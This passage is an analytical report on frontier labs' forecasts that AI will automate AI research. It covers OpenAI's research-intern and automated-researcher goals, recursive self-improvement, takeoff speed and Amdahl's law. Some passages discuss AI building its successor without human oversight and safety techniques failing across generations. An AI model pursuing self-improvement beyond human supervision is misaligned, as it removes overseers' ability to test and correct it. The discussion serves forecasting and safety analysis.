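# When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say AI will automate AI research

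## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of building better AI, from choosing questions to designing and running experiments, writing code and judging results. In 1965 the statistician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would improve itself, with each version better at improving the next, until an "intelligence explosion" followed, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use their own models to help build the next ones, and their leaders have said publicly when they expect those models to do most or all of the work.

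Similar statements about automating AI research often refer to different things. One speaker may mean a program that completes a few days of work when told to, while another may mean a system that trains its own successor without human direction. Some speakers give a date and a probability, and others only announce a target.

### The companies and who speaks for them

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its chief executive is Sam Altman and its chief scientist is Jakub Pachocki. In autumn 2025, Pachocki gave the company's two dates: September 2026 for an automated "research intern" and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

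Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, forecasts "powerful AI", also known as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder and then head of policy, described the state of the art as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American. In 2026 Clark wrote on the subject alone in the newsletter *Import AI*, which is not a company publication, and with Marina Favaro in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published.

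Demis Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when Axios published *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He then became chair of the unit and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over running the unit as a senior vice-president, as Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Any forecast Hassabis made after the change therefore no longer comes from the person in charge of the models.

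### What the work consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. To build one, a company first trains a very large neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data (pre-training). The company then trains it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools (post-training), in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts earn a reward. Researchers also do a great deal of smaller work around these large runs. In the sequence that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes, they think up an improvement, write tests to judge it, write the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the winning ideas to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

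In the research group Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho try to list this work task by task. They group more than sixty tasks into six phases of the research cycle. They considered sorting the tasks by training stage but decided against it, partly because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, turn up in every stage. The examples below come from their list and from typical duties of researchers and engineers at AI companies.

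| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Dividing computing power among rival projects |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning an experiment to test a hypothesis |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for that experiment |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run and restoring it when it fails |
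| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Interpreting an unexpected result |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main results |

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A rating of 2 means a person still directs and reviews everything, and a 4 means the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, which it calls quite subjective.

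So far, automation has gone furthest in the middle of the table. The researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* all expected AI to take over implementation, such as coding and debugging, in the next five years, rather than forming hypotheses or analyzing results. In August 2026, OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor) by Epoch's phases. Every category had grown since January, with marked increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Clark (2026) similarly writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it is unclear how much of the research it can automate.

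The work humans still do is mostly research judgment, or "taste", which means deciding which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up. People disagree about how much this protects the human role. Favaro and Clark argue that paradigm-changing ideas come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, a system with mediocre taste could still advance the field.

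### Four milestones

The phrase "automating AI research" can refer to any of four achievements, and forecasts of them can lie years apart.

In the most modest forecast, people still do the research and AI tools make parts of it quicker. This has already happened, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some participants thought this no more remarkable than the move from paper to spreadsheets.

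The next kind is AI that completes tasks a person has specified, such as OpenAI's research intern. AI that runs whole projects needs only a goal, and decides for itself which experiments to run and what the results mean. This is roughly what OpenAI wants by 2028. The line between the two is blurred. In a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

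The last milestone is AI that builds its successor without people. Here nobody supplies the goal either.

Evidence for an early milestone is only weak evidence for a later one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes three claims: that AI assists research, that better AI strengthens this assistance, and that the process can sustain itself. Proving that AI assists research would not settle the other two claims.

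The last milestone also needs a more precise definition than it usually gets. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI-testing organisation METR, proposes on the blog Planned Obsolescence to ask what would happen to progress if all the people disappeared. Cotra thinks that today it would stop within weeks. At "adequacy", the AIs would keep making some progress alone. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", progress would speed up without the people, just as a chess computer gains nothing from a human partner. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that and supremacy within one more. Cotra adds that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining.

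### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems helping to build their successors; "full" RSI means they do so without needing people. Speakers often leave out the word "full". Anthropic reserves the term RSI for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". OpenAI, as quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, already sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic is referring only to full RSI. Researchers also use "self-improvement" for more limited processes, such as a model training on its own answers. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), this works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

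Whether AI's help with AI research compounds depends partly on how much each gain adds to the next. Suppose that a gain of 10 points in AI ability speeds up research enough to bring another 8, that those 8 bring 6.4, and so on. The gains shrink and the total levels off at 50. If 10 points bring 12 instead, the next round brings 14.4, and the gains keep growing. AI helps AI research in both cases, and an observer who saw only the first round would struggle to tell them apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this balance as a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the figure epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. On that account, the tipping point depends on the whole research system, including its staff and computers, rather than on a particular level of intelligence.

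Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow or gentle takeoff lasts years; a fast one lasts months or less. The date when AI research becomes automated is not enough to predict which will follow. Toner and colleagues describe two futures with the same steady rise in automation. In one, AI's boost to productivity climbs from 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold, and each bottleneck is soon overcome. In the other, further discoveries require more extra research effort than automation can supply, and abilities level off early. The workshop's participants could not agree on evidence that would distinguish these futures in advance, since each side could dismiss an unwelcome result as temporary.

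Part of the difficulty is that progress has several sources. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Shane Legg, multiplies three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year in effective computing power. Automated researchers would affect algorithms soonest. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a widely read fast-takeoff scenario, points out that a better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once, while a better chip takes substantial time to produce at scale.

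So the argument depends largely on whether software improvements alone can sustain a takeoff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past data that the feedback could outpace diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues allow for growth whose rate keeps rising, which in theory reaches infinity in finite time. They add that real systems meet friction well before that point and their growth slows into an S-curve, but they say it is unknown where that slowdown would begin for AI research.

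### Amdahl's law

The most common argument for a gentle takeoff comes from computer engineering. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *f* of the work speeds up by a factor *S*, then, in the form given in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*).

If a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. The work AI doesn't speed up grows from 20% of the schedule to about 70%. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the overall speedup can't exceed five times.

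Anthropic reports meeting this in practice: as Claude wrote more of the code, human review of the code became the new bottleneck.

Amdahl's law also shows how much a fast forecast has to assume. According to figures collected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the AI 2027 scenario has research running 5 times faster with a "superhuman coder", 25 times faster with a superhuman AI researcher and 250 times faster with a superintelligent one. By the formula, a 25-fold gain requires AI to speed up at least 96% of the work, and a 250-fold gain requires at least 99.6%. The scenario could still be right, because the formula holds that share fixed while the scenario has it rising over time. Toner and colleagues describe a possibility that would work against that rise, which they call the expanding pie. As AI takes over old tasks, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people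 can do.

### Why the pace matters for safety

Companies that take a gradualist approach to AI safety expect abilities to grow in steps small enough that they can test and safeguard each one before the next. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards, and check their models against them. This approach requires time between model generations and people who understand what they are checking. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to shorten that time and weaken that understanding.

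Clark illustrates the danger with a compounding error. If a technique for keeping models in line with human intentions works 99.9% of the time and its errors compound with each generation, reliability falls to about 95% after 50 generations and roughly 60% after 500. Gradualist planning is supposed to catch such errors along the way. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities, and that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

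### Five things to ask

With any forecast, a reader should ask what event the speaker means, by what date, with what probability and under what conditions, and whether the statement is a prediction, a company goal or a measurement.

In May 2026, Clark forecast at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involved would happen by the end of 2028. Clark means a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, so the forecast could come true without any company letting a model try. Clark expects models to become creative enough to replace human researchers "if scaling trends continue". The forecast is one person's prediction. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that would count against the forecast but wouldn't refute it, because it allows up to a 40% chance of that outcome.

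A goal differs from a prediction because a company may set one knowing that it will probably miss. It shows what the company is spending money and effort on. Reporters tend to blur the difference. The Information called OpenAI's two dates a "very specific prediction", but OpenAI itself speaks of a goal for the intern. In September 2026 the company announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached that goal. A measurement concerns the present, so its reliability depends on who made it and what definition they used. OpenAI both defined the intern and judged that it had built one.

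## OpenAI's dates for a research intern and an automated researcher

OpenAI set its first deadline of this kind in July 2023, more than two years before it named September 2026 and March 2028. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The usual methods depend on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI expected them to fail once models became much smarter than their judges. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast computing power and have it work out how to align superintelligence.

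The team planned to train the model on work that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help judge it. It would then search the model automatically for bad behaviour and worrying signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods detected them.

The four-year deadline was for solving the alignment problem. Leike put the end date at mid-2027 in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The automated researcher was the means of solving the problem, so it would have had to exist well before then. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort, and said a solution would have to come with evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

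The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and soon joined Anthropic. The automated researcher planned in 2023 was meant solely for alignment, but in September 2026 OpenAI described alignment as one use of a more general system, writing that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

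### The livestream of October 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced its two current dates in a livestream on 28 October. Pachocki introduced them as "our internal goals and goal timelines" and said that OpenAI "absolutely may be quite wrong" about them. For September 2026, the company was planning on "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power. Pachocki thought this was "actually quite close". For March 2028, it was planning on "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which Pachocki also called a "fully automated AI researcher".

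Altman then restated both dates more cautiously. He said OpenAI "may be totally wrong" and had "set goals and missed them miserably before", but that it was "plausible" the company would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by the first date and "a legitimate AI researcher" by the second. He repeated the warning on X, writing "We may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Both dates were therefore goals that OpenAI's leaders thought plausible, but they gave no probabilities, and "plausible" could mean a 30% chance or a 70% chance.

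OpenAI had not yet settled what the 2028 system would have to do. A viewer asked when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded". He said the goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means".

Pachocki supported the dates with a measure of progress, the time a person would need to do the tasks a model can do. Pachocki put this at about five hours for the models of the time, because they matched the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Pachocki said that better algorithms and more thinking time would let models do longer tasks. Thinking time could still increase a great deal, Pachocki argued, because it would be reasonable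 to use entire data centres for a problem as important as a scientific breakthrough.

If an intern's longest tasks take a person three eight-hour days, the length of the tasks a model can complete had to grow almost fivefold, from five hours to 24, in under a year. Contest problems also come with a precise statement and an automatic check of the answer. Much research has neither, so a model that can solve five-hour contest problems might not be able to complete five-hour research tasks.

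Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data centres at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. The company hoped eventually to add one gigawatt a week, at about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life, but had not committed to this. These totals cover everything OpenAI does, including ChatGPT. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that OpenAI planned to use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for its automated research systems.

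Outside reaction at the time was mixed. The Information called an automated AI researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. This goal was one reason OpenAI had worked so hard on its models' coding, since a model that codes well can also run experiments. John-Anthony Disotto of TechRadar was more doubtful, arguing that an AI intern would be useless until it was completely accurate, because someone would have to keep checking its work. That standard is too strict, since human interns make mistakes and are still useful. But how much checking the agents need is a fair question, and OpenAI later published some figures on it.

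### What "intern" came to mean

In their prepared remarks, Altman and Pachocki did not say which tasks an intern would have to complete or how often it would have to succeed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Pachocki wanted the intern to handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. Neither condition is in those remarks or in the definition OpenAI eventually used.

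In March 2026, Pachocki defined an intern more specifically, in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, as a system that could take over tasks "that would take a person a few days". By then OpenAI's staff were using Codex, the company's coding agent, for most of their coding. A year earlier, Pachocki had typed all code by hand, without even autocomplete. Now, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, AI could finish experiments over a weekend that had once taken Pachocki a week of coding. Pachocki still would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

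Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection to OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that coding agents had driven much of the excitement about automated research. He called the agents incredibly useful and said they raised the question of whether AI could do similar things in science beyond coding.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the goal, and gave its fullest definition so far.

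| Date | Source | What the intern is |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pachocki, livestream | A system that uses a lot of computing power to "meaningfully accelerate" researchers |
| 28 October 2025 | Altman, livestream | "Sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" |
| March 2026 | Pachocki, interview | A system that takes on delegated tasks a person would need a few days for |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI, announcing success | A system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

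Pachocki named one part of OpenAI's standard, the length of the tasks, almost six months before the announcement, and it stayed the same. If anything, the wording became stricter, changing from "a person" to "a skilled researcher".

The phrases "well-defined" and "under human direction" came late, appearing only in the last row. Both fit the ordinary meaning of "intern", since interns aren't usually expected to set a laboratory's agenda, but they leave out much of what makes research difficult. The word "including" makes the definition even looser. The system must manage some tasks that take a few days, but no number or success rate is specified, so a system could meet the definition whether it finished one in ten such tasks or nine in ten.

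The definition no longer includes two things Pachocki mentioned in October: the speedup the intern would give researchers and the scale of its computing. OpenAI still believes that agents speed up researchers, but its evidence is indirect. In the post, it describes its findings as consistent with "the broader impression many of us have internally". It also gives spending per person but does not say whether the system runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

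Nobody outside OpenAI could have used its October 2025 statements to decide whether it had succeeded, whereas the Superalignment plan had at least named an outside audience to convince. OpenAI had published so little of a standard that it would be unfair to say it lowered one. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. It also noted three qualifiers in the definition: the tasks are well-defined, a human is steering, and the work lasts days, not months. Other coverage, including *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026), took the announcement at face value.

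"We now have an AI research intern", Altman told 2,500 developers at OpenAI's DevDay conference on 29 September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), he said that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would get there within 12 months. OpenAI had been less confident than that in October 2025, when Altman described the intern as a goal the company might totally fail to reach.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

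Most of the evidence in OpenAI's September post is about activity. At the start of 2026, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI calculated these amounts using the prices it charges outside customers, so its own costs may differ.

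Median use of about $600 a day comes to about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The 90th percentile is above $7,000 a day, so the top tenth of users must use more than twice as much as the entire bottom half. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The most quoted figure compares how long agents run with how long people work. Before June 2026, all the agents in the research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, or 24.8 hours per person per workday. One agent running nonstop would come to about that total, as would four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours each. OpenAI says that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once.

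Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but it measures only running time. Six hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours spent finding a serious bug. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, also objected that the figure does not count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. The figure therefore cannot show that research at OpenAI has become three times faster.

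Use of coding agents has also risen outside OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post on the day of the announcement that coding with agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it did for "pretty much everyone else". Willison (2026) also thought that recursive self-improvement had become OpenAI's "new AGI", and noted that OpenAI's announcement used the abbreviation RSI without explaining it.

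Counting experiments measures research more directly than running time does. OpenAI counts experiments per "active experimenter", and in August 2026 this figure reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex. But OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew significantly over the period, which allows more experiments whether or not agents help to set them up. Separating the two causes would require comparing researchers who had the same computing power but used agents to different degrees, and the post doesn't do this. One also can't tell from a count whether the extra experiments were worth running.

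Some of the most convincing evidence concerns help with broken experiments. OpenAI researchers have traditionally gone to other teams for this help, and several teams held office hours to provide it. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions so it could work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. This suggests that agents have taken over this work, because researchers who were not getting answers would presumably have kept asking.

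Agents still do little of the planning. Using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write. That share is a rough guide, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and produce. A decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines, so planning would look small by this measure even if agents did a lot of it. But OpenAI also states in its post that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

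OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research will probably not rise as fast as the activity figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will slow it, as in Amdahl's law, and because computing power may become a tighter limit.

### How often the agents succeed

The definition of an intern is based on completing tasks, so success rates test it more directly than spending does. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them between January and July 2026. It then sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

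OpenAI's sample includes only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and leaves out cases where the classifier was unsure. This favours tasks with a clear right answer. OpenAI also dropped data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which makes the trends less noisy but removes the rarer kinds of work. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage. The results therefore describe the work people already give to agents, which may be easier to automate than the rest of their work.

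Over the six months to the summer, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range also involved at least one human intervention. Even if the agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have finished fewer than half without help.

This is far from the five hours that Pachocki gave for the models of October 2025. Both figures can be right, because one comes from a programming contest and the other from ordinary research, where instructions are incomplete and a person may need to step in. The percentage doesn't show whether an intervention was a one-line clarification or the correction of a serious mistake.

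OpenAI's definition mentions tasks of "a few days", but the longest tasks for which the post's text gives a figure would take a person at most one working day. Constantin reported that at DevDay three weeks later, Tejal Patwardhan, who leads post-training research at OpenAI, said the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. This is stronger evidence because it excludes tasks completed with human help, but it still covers only day-long tasks, and by her figure the models failed or needed help on up to two-thirds of them.

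This is all consistent with OpenAI's announcement. An intern works under direction, so people can intervene, and the word "including" requires only some successes on longer tasks. The data support a modest reading of the claim, that by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents could do many well-specified jobs lasting hours, often with some help, and were getting better at them. The data don't show how often the agents could finish jobs lasting several days.

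### What remains for March 2028

OpenAI kept the second date when it announced the first success. Its September post reported "strong progress" towards building the researcher by then.

The intern is meant to handle tasks of up to a few days, while the researcher is meant to deliver what Pachocki called "larger research projects". OpenAI has not said how long those projects would be. In Kahn's description, the researcher could also set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. It may consist of many agents. Will Douglas Heaven wrote in the MIT Technology Review article that OpenAI is planning such a system, and that Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" that can keep working indefinitely.

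It is less clear than it was how independent the automated researcher should be. In October 2025 Pachocki called the 2028 system "fully automated", but in September 2026 OpenAI described the aim as a researcher "that can work under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible if supervision means that people set the overall goal, read the results and can stop the work. If it means that people must approve each step, a system in March 2028 might meet the 2026 description but not the 2025 one.

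OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November 2026, subtitled "The jagged frontier", which shows more of how far the company still has to go. It sorts the measurements into inputs, process and outputs, which the September post did not do. The inputs include the cost of agents relative to human labour. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and an index of the models' capabilities.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents now finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They do so without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. Udinmwen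 also reported OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

A large research project contains many tasks of two to four hours, and later ones depend on earlier ones. If an agent had a 46% chance of completing each of four such tasks, and any failure ended the project, it would complete all four about 4% of the time. The real odds are probably better, since an agent can notice a mistake and try again. Patwardhan's figure of more than a third for day-long tasks also suggests that 4% is too low, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Still, the calculation shows why a system can do well on short tasks and be unable to run a project.

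The uneven results also matter because an automated researcher that monitored training runs well but could not write inference code would have to wait for a person whenever it needed some. To build a system that delivers whole projects, OpenAI would need to raise the weakest abilities, not only the average.

OpenAI has until March 2028 to do this, and the rise in success rates during 2026 is a reason not to dismiss the date. The result will be hard to judge because OpenAI's descriptions of the researcher don't specify a success rate, a project length or an outside judge. The company could again define the goal in the same post that announces it has met it.

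## OpenAI's claim that takeoff has begun and will be gentle

*The Gentle Singularity* (2025), which Altman posted on his blog on 10 June, opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." This was four months before OpenAI gave its dates for an automated intern and researcher. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can turn back. "The singularity" is an older name for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman used both terms to reassure readers. He wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

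Altman based this claim mainly on AI's use in research. Scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive, and he thought the most important thing about advanced AI was perhaps that it could speed up AI research. If people could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". He called the current situation "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but did not claim that any system was rewriting its own code without people. He also described two slower feedback loops. In one, the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and in the other, robots might one day build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

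Altman expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He speculated that by 2035 humanity might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Even so, he thought living through these changes would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

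### From a preference to a forecast

In February 2023, OpenAI treated a gentle takeoff as a goal. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published under Altman's name, considered whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the takeoff after it would be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would give them more time to learn from experience how to make the systems safe, and give society more time to adapt. An early start seemed to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less "compute overhang".

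A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly turn to AI. If AGI arrives while suitable chips are scarce, its developers can run only a limited number of copies until more chips are made. If it arrives after decades of chip-making, they could run enormous numbers at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this argument in more detail and adds a premise it needs, that a year during takeoff is worth more for safety than a year before it. It also concedes that even if a slow takeoff is safer, and more likely if AGI comes early, early AGI may not be the safest path overall.

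OpenAI's spending has since weakened the argument, because a shortage of chips can't hold back a takeoff for long if the company has committed to 30 gigawatts of data centres. OpenAI could answer that hardware causes an overhang only when it sits unused, and that its models use new capacity as it arrives. But if automated researchers found a way to get ten times as much out of existing chips, the effect would be much like finding a large stock of unused chips.

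In its 2023 plan, OpenAI also wrote that even if the transition began slowly, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". It thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Altman's 2025 essay contains neither point, and he did not explain what had changed. One change, The Decoder reported, was that OpenAI had come to see AGI as a continuous process rather than one dramatic breakthrough, but a continuous process can still be fast.

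### Three claims under one title

The phrase "gentle singularity" combines three claims that need different evidence: that AI has begun to improve AI, that its abilities will grow smoothly, and that people will find the change mild.

The claim that self-improvement has begun is the best supported, provided it means only that AI helps researchers. Altman's evidence in June 2025 was what scientists had told OpenAI, and he cited no study. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the scientists' wages shouldn't have doubled or tripled along with their output. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied with a chatbot's list of reasons why pay would lag years behind output, such as fixed contracts and employers keeping part of the gain. Wages are a poor measure, but nobody in the exchange offered a better one. The usage data OpenAI published in September 2026 is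 firmer evidence that AI helps with research.

The word "larval" implies more than this, because a larva normally grows into an adult. Reports of higher productivity can't show that AI's help with research will compound.

Altman argued from recent history that growth would be smooth. He asked readers to think back to 2020 and compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded then with what the five years had been like. Progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". That fits an exponential, which looks the same from every point along it, but this is true whether the doubling time is a year or a week, so smooth growth can be slow or fast. An exponential also has a constant doubling time, whereas doing a decade of research in a year would shorten the doubling time sharply. Altman was also using a record from years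 when people did nearly all the research to forecast a period when they would not.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses the face of Mount Everest to illustrate how a takeoff can be smooth without being slow. Each point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. People used to call this a "slow takeoff".

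Smooth growth in ability can also have abrupt effects. Suppose an agent needs to get 50 steps right in a row to finish a project. Raising its success rate on each step from 90% to 99% would take it from useless to useful, because it would finish about 60% of projects instead of about 0.5%.

Altman's evidence that people will find the change mild is that they have found it mild so far. He observed that most people got used to machines that talk after some initial shock, and that wonders "become routine". In an earlier podcast interview, reported by Windows Central, he similarly expected an "unbelievably rapid rate of improvement" in technology within five years but "surprisingly little" effect on society. Mowshowitz objected that the world would become strange once superintelligence had been built, so being close to building it wouldn't make the world look strange. He also thought life seemed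 normal partly because most people had not worked out what the existing tools could do.

If Mowshowitz is right about that, daily life has stayed calm because people adopt AI slowly, and the calm is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving. An AI company can adopt an improvement much faster than the public can, by using it in the next training run. Research inside the companies could therefore speed up several times over while daily life stayed much the same, and the public would have little warning.

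### A decade in a year, or in a month

Altman's figures for faster research amount to a tenfold speed-up (a decade of research in a year) and a 120-fold one (a decade in a month). The table compares these with the productivity gains that scientists reported in 2025, generously treating those gains as a speed-up of research as a whole. The last column is calculated using Amdahl's law.

| Speed-up | Time for ten years of research | Research done during a three-month safety review | Smallest share of the work AI must speed up |
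|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 years | 6 months' worth | 50% |
| 3 times | 3 years 4 months | 9 months' worth | 67% |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2.5 years' worth | 90% |
| 120 times | 1 month | 30 years' worth | 99.2% |

The five years of progress that Altman asked readers to look back on would take six months at the tenfold rate and about 15 days at the 120-fold rate. People had five years to get used to the systems that now seem routine.

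Faster research wouldn't speed up every source of progress equally. By the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, effective computing power now doubles about 3.5 times a year, and better algorithms account for about 1.6 of those doublings. If automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast and changed nothing else, effective computing power would double about 18 times a year, roughly five times as often as now. The increase would be smaller if new algorithms became harder to find.

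A takeoff at the tenfold rate could be gentle if getting from human-level AI to something far beyond it takes a great deal of research. A three-year takeoff would contain 30 years' worth of research at the old pace. At the 120-fold rate, even a one-year takeoff would require 120 years' worth, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's view that humanity is already "close to building digital superintelligence". If superintelligence is close, research at that rate would reach it in days or weeks.

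Altman wrote "if we can", so he was not forecasting either speed. But these speeds are the essay's only figures for what automated research might bring, and the larger one meets any usual definition of a fast takeoff.

### The case for a slow decade

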